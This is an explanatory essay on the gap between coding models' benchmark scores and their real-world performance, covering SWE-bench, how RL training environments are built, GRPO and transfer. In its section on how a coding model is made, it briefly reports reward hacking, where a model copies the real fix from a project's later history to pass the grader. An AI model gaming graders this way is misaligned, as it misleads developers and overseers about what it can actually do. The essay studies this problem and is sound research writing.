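# Why coding models trained by reinforcement learning can score better on benchmarks than in real work

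## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Coding models are language models that write and change software. Developers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with graders. They improve the models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly graded attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Results in ordinary software work have often lagged behind benchmark scores. The benchmark gap is the difference between what a model's benchmark score suggests it can do and what it achieves in real work.

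One explanation of the gap comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed that this was confusing and gave an example. A user who is "vibe coding" (building a program by instructing a model in plain language) runs into a bug and asks the model to fix it. The model responds with warm agreement, but its fix introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model responds just as warmly and brings back the first. The two bugs can alternate like this indefinitely.

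Sutskever named no model or project, so his example is an illustration and only weak evidence. But it does show a limit of the tests. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell training tasks, note that developers typically build benchmarks for a single turn, in which the model gets one request and gives one answer, which is then graded. The loop between two bugs appears only when a user makes another request.

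### How a coding model is made

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the model to predict each fragment from the ones before it. Sutskever remarked to Patel that developers have little to decide about which data to use at this stage, because they include everything.

Later stages are more selective. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of them for one coding model, whose weights anyone can download. The team continued training a general pre-trained model on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, with a large share of code. About 600 billion of these tokens showed whole software projects, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The team then trained specialised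 versions for software engineering, web development and other work, and used them to teach a single final model. The later part of this process uses RL, which needs environments.

An environment is a training task together with its instructions, files, tools and automatic grader. (Barber and Denain use the term more narrowly, for the actions open to the model and the setting in which it takes them, and count the instructions and grader as a separate "task".) A typical coding environment contains a copy of a software project from when it had a known bug. The model can read and edit files and run commands, and the grader then runs tests on the result.

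The algorithm learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, for an average score of 0.25. The passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore want tasks of moderate difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they look for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said that a task might be ready to discard once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

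An attempt can involve thousands of actions. In the simple version of RL that Sutskever described, the model receives a grade only at the end, and that grade is applied to every action in the attempt. Anything the grader doesn't check has no effect on the grade, which makes reward hacking possible. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. One researcher gave Barber and Denain the example of a model that looks through a project's later history to find the real fix and copy it.

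### One benchmark task, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, is structured much like these environments. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories, which store a project's code and its history. They kept pull requests that the project's maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue"), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had software developers screen 1,699 of them for clarity and fairness, and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers treated it as a standard measure until February 2026, when OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer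 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The issue text is a bug report by Robert Grosse titled *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks new usernames against a pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username that ends in a line break gets through. Grosse explained the problem and suggested a corrected pattern.

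The model receives this text and the repository as it stood before the repair. It has to find the right file and edit it, working through a harness, the software that gives a model tools, prompts and a control loop. The original human-written change, called the reference fix or gold patch, alters two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each of Django's two username checks. Grosse had also proposed a different opening symbol, but the contributor who wrote the fix kept the old one after finding that it behaved identically here. A model's fix would be correct with either opening symbol.

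Hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the model does not see, grade each code change. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change. Two tests in a later copy of Django's tests, in Debian's *test_validators.py*, fit this description. Each gives one of Django's username checks a name that ends in a line break, and passes only if the check rejects it. Both fail on the old code, which accepts the name. Pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works. Many older tests in the same file could do this, such as one that checks that Django rejects "password" as a password. Across SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

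A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. A model's score is usually its pass@1, the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt.

The Django task is small, and so are most of the others. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who screened the tasks expected 39% to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and nearly half of all tasks come from Django. The screening contributes to this skew because it removes requests whose wording leaves the goal open, which are a large part of what working programmers receive.

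Test results can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the original SWE-bench in which a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that the library ignores a setting. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning with one exact wording, which the project's developers had agreed on among themselves and which does not appear in the user's report. Almost any sensible repair therefore fails. This is a false negative, a correct code change that the tests reject. A false positive is a wrong change that the tests accept, for instance because it breaks something that no test covers.

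### Sutskever's two explanations

Sutskever offered Patel two possible reasons why models might do so well on benchmarks and still repeatedly fail to fix a bug. The one he called more whimsical is that RL may leave models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", and so unable to do some basic things. On this view, the training method causes the problem, which could persist however well developers chose their tasks.

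Sutskever's other explanation is that benchmarks influence which RL environments companies choose. Pre-training didn't require much thought about which data to use, but RL does, because the range of possible environments is vast. He has heard that all the companies have teams that do nothing but produce new environments. Those teams want the next model to look good on release day, which depends on benchmarks, so they ask what training would improve the scores. Sutskever thought that this happens "inadvertently" and "could explain a lot of what's going on".

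Benchmark-targeted training, the practice he describes, means training on environments chosen or built to resemble a benchmark, without using its actual test items. It differs from contamination, which is exposure during training to a benchmark's actual tasks or answers. The Qwen Team, for example, split pull requests into a buggy state, a fix and a set of tests, much as the makers of SWE-bench had done, and removed any that overlapped with the benchmarks it planned to report. This filter guards against contamination but doesn't make the remaining tasks any less like the benchmark's. The team had no obvious reason to reduce that resemblance, since repairing real bugs in real projects is good practice for a coding model.

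Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark would not by itself open a gap between benchmark scores and real work. Sutskever's account also depends on "generalization of the models actually being inadequate". Suppose a developer trains a model on imitation SWE-bench tasks and its score rises by twenty points. If the model has become a better programmer in general, its everyday work improves too, and the higher score reflects that improvement. A gap opens only if transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks, is weak. The training tasks must also lean towards the benchmark, because a model that learned nothing beyond them could still do ordinary work well if they were a fair sample of that work.

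Sutskever illustrated the premise with two students. The first wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique, and becomes one of the best. The second finds the contests fun, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every existing contest problem, generate variations to get more, and train on all of them.

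The analogy shows that a contest result is weaker evidence of general ability when a great deal of contest practice went into producing it. The student with 100 hours has the brighter prospects because reaching a high level so quickly is a sign of some broader talent, which Sutskever called the "it" factor and did not define further. The analogy does not imply that the long practice did the other student any harm. Benchmark scores are likewise weaker evidence of general ability after a great deal of practice, even if that practice made the model somewhat better at everything. Patel raised the difficulty that pre-training might itself be a kind of 10,000 hours, which the model gets automatically in every subject. Sutskever replied that pre-training is very hard to reason about and that he did not think it had a human analogue.

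He offered all of this tentatively. He said he was not sure how the bug loop was possible, and that people do not yet understand what they mean by the disconnect between test results and real-world performance. Later in the conversation he was firmer about generalisation, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this the most fundamental problem. This was also a judgement, and he presented no measurements to support it.

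The best-known line from the exchange is Patel's. He liked the suggestion that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", because they care too much about evals (benchmarks or tests). Others have since credited the line to Sutskever, the more famous speaker, including the newsletter writer Anatol Wegner. The joke is good but slightly misleading, because reward hacking means getting the grade without doing the task, whereas a model that has practised on imitation benchmark tasks really does solve the benchmark's tasks. It is less clear what else the model can do.

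Patel also inferred two remedies from this account. Developers could widen the range of environments, so that a model practises building good applications and exercising judgement about a codebase as well as winning contests. Or they could look for training methods that make progress on one kind of task improve performance on others. He seemed to suspect that Sutskever had the better methods in mind. Those methods would address weak transfer between tasks. More varied environments would make practice less skewed towards the benchmark but leave transfer as weak as before, which could be expensive if every kind of work needs its own set of tasks.

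### Three links and their rivals

Sutskever's account makes three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The claim of resemblance is that developers train their models in environments that look like the benchmarks on which they report scores. Records of how companies commission, build and filter environments can help test it. Whether the resemblance is intended matters little, since a team could end up with tasks like SWE-bench's simply because old pull requests are plentiful and come with tests.

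The weak-transfer claim is that training on environments that resemble a benchmark raises the benchmark score more than it raises performance on other kinds of work. Experiments can test this by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. If other work improved about as much as the benchmark score, this explanation for the gap between benchmarks and real work would fail, even if the environments closely resembled the benchmark.

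The claim about size is that these two facts together explain much of the benchmark gap. This is the hardest claim to establish, because even if resemblance is common and transfer is weak, most of the gap could come from other causes.

There are four main candidates for that somewhere else.

- Contamination: the model met the benchmark's tasks or their published fixes during training, and its score partly reflects memory.
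- Faulty tests: the graders accept wrong changes or reject right ones, so that the score misstates what the model did even on the benchmark's own tasks.
- Qualities that no test measures: a change can pass every test and still be clumsy or hard to maintain, and one researcher reminded Barber and Denain that among the many solutions that pass, some make better engineering trade-offs.
- Harness and set-up differences: a score belongs to a model together with the software and machines around it, and Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 where its developer, using another harness, had reported 57.6%.

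Hardware alone can change a benchmark score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic held the model, harness and tasks fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and varied only the computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most resources than with the least.

These rival explanations predict different things, so they can be tested. If memorization inflates a score, the score should fall on new tasks built in exactly the same way as the old ones. If the cause is benchmark-targeted training that transfers poorly, the score should hold up on those new tasks but fall when the kind of work changes. If the benchmark fails to measure some qualities of good code, experienced programmers should find those qualities lacking in code that has already passed. Faulty tests are harder to fit into this comparison because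 false negatives, where a test rejects correct code, lower scores. On their own, they would make models look worse on the benchmark than they are.

These categories overlap somewhat. The Qwen Team found that the skills models learned from records of work in one harness did not carry over strongly to others, so what looks like a harness difference can be weak transfer. Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. A model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce the exact function name or wording that an unfair test requires, and pass where a capable programmer who had only the issue would fail.

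## Where training environments come from

Several research groups have published their training environments and the software that makes them, so for open models it is fairly easy to check whether the environments resemble benchmark tasks. Most of these environments begin as pull requests on GitHub, as SWE-bench's tasks did.

### From pull request to environment

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe the process most fully in *SWE-rebench*. The team, at the cloud company Nebius, automated every step. It downloaded about 450,000 pull requests that addressed reported issues, from more than 30,000 Python repositories. It kept the roughly 153,400 that the project had accepted and that resolved a single issue, touched no more than 15 files, and changed tests as well as other code. The repair of Django's username check is the kind of change that meets these conditions, since it resolved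 one issue with a two-line fix and added a couple of tests.

The team then split each change in two. The edits to test files became the grader, and the remaining edits became the reference fix. The issue text became the model's instructions.

The hard part is getting old software to run, because a project from several years ago may need particular versions of many other packages. A language model read each project's setup files, wrote installation instructions, and revised them when they produced errors. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

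Finally, the team ran the new tests without the fix and again with it. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix, every failing test passed with it, and no passing test began to fail. These checks are the same as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. This left 21,336 tasks, some of which the team set aside for a public leaderboard.

SWE-bench also shaped the quality control. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the ratings from OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified, then used it to label every new task for clarity, difficulty and fairness of the tests. Its predictions were only 79% accurate on clarity and 67% on the tests. Still, a developer who uses the labels to choose training tasks is choosing tasks that resemble SWE-bench Verified in these respects.

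An earlier collection, SWE-Gym, follows SWE-bench even more closely. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 repositories and got 64,689 candidate tasks. They picked 11 repositories, spent about 200 hours setting up the old software by hand, and checked the tasks with SWE-bench's validation script. The 2,438 tasks that passed average 10 fail-to-pass tests each, against 9 in SWE-bench, but their reference fixes are about twice as long.

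Pull requests that come with both an issue and tests are scarce, so other groups found ways to do without one or the other. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) started from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history. A model wrote tests for commits that had none, and wrote the missing issue text from the fix and the failing tests. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) instead took working projects and broke them by having a model rewrite a function, making mechanical edits such as deleting a loop, or undoing an old pull request. If existing tests then failed, the broken code became a task, and a model wrote the bug report. Creating 50,137 tasks this way cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

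Newer collections are broader. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) extended the Nebius method to 20 programming languages. It also released a further 120,000 tasks with less preparation, using instructions that a model wrote from pull requests. *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments, but rates only about 10,000 of them as high quality.

| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Origin of the tasks |
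|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 2,438 | 11 | Real issues and fixes |
| R2E-Gym (2025) | 8,135, or 4,578 without SWE-bench's repositories | 10 in the smaller set | Past commits, with model-written issues |
| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,137 | 128 | Bugs planted in working code |
| SWE-rebench (2025) | 21,336 | 3,468 | Real issues and fixes |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,079 | 3,617 | Real issues and fixes in 20 languages |
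| OpenSWE (2026) | 45,320 | About 12,800 | Pull requests |

SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith all excluded SWE-bench's 12 repositories from their training data. Like the Qwen Team's filter, this did not remove the resemblance to the benchmark, which was mostly intentional.

### The benchmark as a yardstick

These groups also used SWE-bench to decide which training tasks were good. For each of their ways of planting bugs, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on a stronger model's successful fixes, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Undoing pull requests gave the best score, 9.2%. The researchers had expected this because these tasks were "most reflective" of the benchmark. Two other methods came within a point of that score, well inside the margin of error, while asking a model to plant bugs gave only 5.7%. The researchers then gathered more examples of two of the better kinds to train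 their final model, and reported its score on the same benchmark.

If researchers keep the methods that raise a SWE-bench score and drop the others, training tasks will gradually come to suit SWE-bench, even though nobody here was trying to game it. This may be the best support for Sutskever's use of the word "inadvertently".

It is less clear how close the resemblance has to be. Jain and colleagues trained one model on real issues and another on model-written ones, and the two scored 28.0% and 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified. But *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, a 2026 paper on another large collection, reports that a model trained on SWE-smith's planted bugs did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym's much smaller set of real issues. It concludes that real data is inherently more effective. That doesn't quite follow, because SWE-bench Verified also consists of real issues, so real tasks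 may just match the test better rather than teach more.

### What developers disclose

The research collections are used directly to train commercial models. The Qwen Team took some of the RL tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and built others itself from pull requests. It also synthesised about 800,000 tasks by planting bugs, starting from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and two similar projects.

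Other Chinese developers describe much the same method. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai reports more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages, with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two kinds of test.

MiniMax departs further from the format in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The pull requests it uses cover more than ten languages and include new features and speed improvements, each with its own kind of test. In some tasks, instead of fixing a bug, the model must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. In others, the model must build a whole application, which a second model launches and clicks through to check that it works.

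Moonshot has disclosed more about the scale of this training than about its content. It trained *Kimi K2* (2025) in what it calls "real and synthetic environments". For the later Kimi K3, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it ran RL in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines. A model attempts the same task many times, so the number of sandboxes is a poor guide to how many different tasks there were or what they looked like. Published environments are more useful to an outsider who wants to compare them with benchmarks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) released a set of its environments together with a small model.

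### What developers buy

The companies behind the leading closed models publish no comparable account of their environments. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who sell to these companies, and much of it is about money. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counts more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. It also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train and develop its ChatGPT Agent. Such replicas often cost about $20,000 each.

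Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though very complex software tasks can cost $20,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much. Developers also make environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Sellers often don't know what happens to a task after they deliver it.

None of the interviewees whom Barber and Denain quote says that buyers ask for imitations of named benchmarks. The closest is a founder's remark that coding environments used to be simple "SWE-bench Verified tasks" and are becoming more like a real workplace, with a code editor and issue-tracking software. The benchmark's name had evidently become a name for a type of product, though the founder thought that type was becoming less common. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has openly offered bounties for environments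 based on prominent benchmarks, but that is not evidence of what closed laboratories order privately.

Training environments could also come to resemble benchmarks without any AI developer asking for it. According to Mechanize, a company that sells environments, developers also buy benchmarks and will pay more per test case for them. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people who create widely used benchmarks are probably the best at making training tasks. If the same people make both, the environments and benchmarks are likely to look alike.

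### Four kinds of training for the test

"Training for the benchmark" can mean at least four different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most serious problem is contamination, which means training on the test items themselves. The clearest case documented here involves office work, not code. MiniMax started a training collection with a usable subset of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks, and kept them alongside many new ones. It also reports a score of 50.0 on GDPval-AA, a version of the same benchmark. That score is contaminated to the extent that the scored tasks were also used in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment that also trained on benchmark tasks, about 280 from SWE-bench, but this is harmless as long as any reported score comes from other tasks.

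Copying a benchmark's format is the best documented of the four. SWE-Gym did it with SWE-bench's own scripts. Z.ai built thousands of command-line tasks in a format called Harbor, partly by giving a model the format's specification, some example tasks and a web page to turn into a new task. Terminal-Bench's tasks are in the Harbor project's repository, according to the references in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), so the training tasks and the benchmark probably have the same layout. Z.ai also says openly that, at a training stage before RL, it added a little "MRCR-like data", meaning variations on an OpenAI test of a different skill, recall in long conversations.

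A developer can also choose which skills to train because a benchmark measures them, without copying the benchmark's tasks. This is closest to what Sutskever described. MiniMax says that Terminal-Bench makes heavy demands on command-line skills, and that it built its Terminal-Gym environments to improve those skills. The tasks come from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. It's hard to tell whether the benchmark was the motive, since a coding model needs command-line skills anyway. The evidence that closed laboratories do this is what Sutskever told Patel, which was partly hearsay.

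Finally, a developer can use benchmark scores to choose among training data, settings or checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. SWE-smith used them to choose among four bug types. The Qwen Team plotted its SWE-bench Verified score as RL went on, and used the same benchmark to compare different numbers of tool-call formats (the ways a model can write its commands to a harness). The team could have used the plots to pick the highest-scoring checkpoint, though they don't prove that it did. Hundreds of such choices might fit a model tightly to the benchmark's 500 tasks, although a single choice among four bug types can't. Outsiders can't count the choices that closed laboratories make.

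### The innocent reading

Most of the resemblance between training environments and SWE-bench has an innocent explanation. People pay to have bugs fixed, and a developer who had never heard of SWE-bench would still need real code, a clear request and an automatic check to train a model to fix them. Pull requests with tests supply all three.

Developers also appear to care about more than the benchmark. The Qwen Team writes that standard tasks such as fixing GitHub issues don't fully capture real work in coding tools, and it built several private benchmarks to guide training towards that work. MiniMax's application-building tasks look like a similar effort. Its range of programming languages could be meant for real work or for benchmarks, since programmers use many languages but MiniMax also reports scores on two multilingual versions of SWE-bench.

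Even so, these methods tilt training towards what the benchmark contains, whatever the developer's aim. The SWE-rebench pipeline dropped more than 95% of the pull requests it started with. Some were dropped because old software would not install, but the rules also excluded any change that came without tests, resolved several issues at once, or touched more than 15 files. The remaining tasks give a model little practice at untested work. SWE-bench also leaves out untested changes, so its scores can't show how well a model would handle them.

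## Why imitating a benchmark could raise its score more than ability

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark creates a gap only if it improves performance on the benchmark more than on real work. The training environments, the benchmark, and the work people want done are each a distribution of tasks, in which some kinds are common and others rare. For example, small repairs to Django are very common in SWE-bench Verified but rare in most programmers' work.

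The transfer ratio is the gain in real work divided by the gain on the benchmark, both in percentage points. Suppose two developers start from the same model and train it in different environments. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Benchmark score | Success in real work | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | |
| After developer A's training | 70% | 46% | 16 / 20 = 0.8 |
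| After developer B's training | 70% | 34% | 4 / 20 = 0.2 |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard, although training raised A's success rate in real work by four times as much as B's. If we define the gap as the benchmark score minus the success rate in real work, training widens it by the benchmark gain times (1 − transfer ratio), which is 4 points for A and 16 for B.

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a developer imitated the benchmark. Real tasks may be harder than the benchmark's, so even very general training could raise success on them more slowly. Comparing two kinds of training that produce the same benchmark gain, as in the table, is more informative. Nobody can measure the ratio exactly because real work has no agreed list of tasks and graders, so experiments have to use other tests as stand-ins for it.

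### How a grade changes the model

Whether a low ratio is likely depends partly on what RL reinforces. A common algorithm for comparing a model's attempts at maths and code tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A group had 64 attempts in the DeepSeekMath experiments and often has 8 elsewhere. An attempt's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

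advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts pass, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, though some developers leave out this penalty.

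Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 for each passing attempt when half the group passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias and a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, the model would learn less from hard questions it has only just begun to solve.

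### Qualities that the grader ignores

One attempt at the Django username task might replace `$` with `\Z` in both patterns, as the reference fix does. Another might keep the faulty patterns and add a special check for line breaks, with the same code written out twice. If both pass the hidden tests, both get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces the clumsy fix as strongly as the neat one.

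Training can indirectly reward a habit that no grader checks for, because the habit becomes more common if attempts that show it pass more often than the rest. Suppose (with invented numbers) that four of eight attempts begin by reproducing the bug, and three of these pass, while only one of the other four does. Half the group passes, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages of the four attempts that reproduce the bug first add up to +2, and those of the other four to −2, so training favours reproducing the bug first. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, both sums would be zero.

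Reproducing a bug is useful in almost any project, so reinforcing that habit should help real work too. But training also reinforces habits that help only on benchmark-like tasks, such as never asking the user what an unclear request means. The grade also leaves out some qualities whose value appears only later, such as how easy the code will be to change next month. And an environment with a single request cannot penalise a model for alternating between two bugs, as in Sutskever's example.

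### Tasks that teach nothing

A group gives no signal when its attempts all pass or all fail, and how often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, all G attempts pass with probability q^G and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* points out that the group therefore gives no signal with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For eight attempts at a task that the model solves 10% of the time, this is 0.1^8 + 0.9^8, or about 43%.

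| Chance that one attempt passes | No signal from 8 attempts | No signal from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |

The formula also implies that learning can lean towards short, benchmark-like tasks even when a developer's collection of environments doesn't. Suppose that half of the tasks are small repairs, which the model completes half the time, and the other half are long projects, which it completes 1% of the time. With eight attempts per task, about 99% of the repair groups carry a signal but only 8% of the project groups do. Repairs then make up about 93% of the groups that carry a signal, despite the even split. Larger groups reduce this imbalance but require more compute. Partial-credit rewards, which depend on the share of checks passed, can also reduce it.

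### Training on the test task

The idea that practice for a type of test can distort comparisons is older than the current boom in RL environments. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called such practice "training on the test task", meaning the use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks to shape a model's training. Unlike contamination, it doesn't involve the actual test questions. Examples include adding question-and-answer templates to pre-training data and choosing a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. The researchers consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Benchmark-targeted training in RL environments is a newer form of it.

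Developers can start imitating a benchmark when they choose pre-training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes software that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps only the top 10% of the text. Sutskever's remark to Patel that pre-training leaves little to decide about data therefore isn't true of every model.

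To measure the effect of such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pre-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for the amount of computing used in pre-training. The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

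The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. As a check, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the practice material. This gave those models a lead about as large as the newer models' original one, and the lead disappeared after all the models were trained further.

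Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no real lead under the usual scoring, which takes the answer text with the highest probability as the model's choice. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Applying the usual ARC scoring to MMLU removed nearly all of their lead there. This suggests that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but may not have known more than the older ones.

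Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where altitude training gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise suggest giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

The comparison measures what models can do after preparation, which may not be what a user wants to know, because someone who uses a model as released benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about RL or code. It does show that a large lead on a benchmark can come from familiarity with the type of question.

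Later experiments support this. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Much of the original disagreement apparently came from differences in how much the models had already practiced for each benchmark.

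*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) gives more direct evidence about RL. Wang and Heckel compared a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of it that other researchers had improved with RL or fine-tuning. In published scores, the improved versions led the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every version a short course of RL, first on one example with its answer and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The second stage rewarded a model when its answer matched the most common answer among its own attempts, and by the end of it the improved versions' lead had almost vanished.

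Models that practise on a benchmark's own questions might remember the answers, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions of one benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The earlier training had evidently taught many of these models little that brief practice on test questions couldn't teach. However, models that had learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

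### An older lesson from video games

RL was known for narrow learning before developers applied it to code. Around 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game, and Procgen, a set of 16 games. Software generates new levels for these games, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. In some games, agents needed thousands of training levels to do equally well on new ones.

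Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) note in *Building2Building* that RL controllers for heating and ventilation still rarely work well in buildings other than the one they trained in. To address this, they simulated 6,000 different buildings.

By analogy, a coding model might need many different environments, and more attempts at the same ones would be a poor substitute. It is hard to say how many would be enough, because the game agents started with no knowledge, whereas a coding model has already read an enormous amount of code and may need far fewer examples to generalize. It is also unclear whether a game level corresponds to a task or a whole repository. SWE-Gym looks reasonably varied if one counts its 2,438 tasks, but much less so if one counts its 11 repositories.

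### The case for shared skills

The opposing theory is that practice on benchmark-like tasks could improve a great deal of other work, because the same skills are useful in both. Almost any programming job involves finding the right file, reading an error message and checking a fix, and RL reinforces these skills whenever they help an attempt pass.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RL teaches rules that still work when the task changes. The paper compares RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model learned to follow a route using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

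The researchers applied both methods to the same starting model, with equal compute. In the text version of the card game, RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Such a steep fall suggests the model kept giving compass directions, and so had become worse at following new instructions but not necessarily at navigating.

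Without some SFT first, RL failed because the model's answers rambled too much, and after too much SFT, RL could not repair the damage. Changing the value of three cards is also a much smaller change than going from short bug repairs to ordinary software work.

Later papers attribute much of the contrast to the SFT training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to training with a single fixed wording of the instructions. When they varied the wording, the trained models also handled new wordings well. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues had trained without long examples of step-by-step reasoning.

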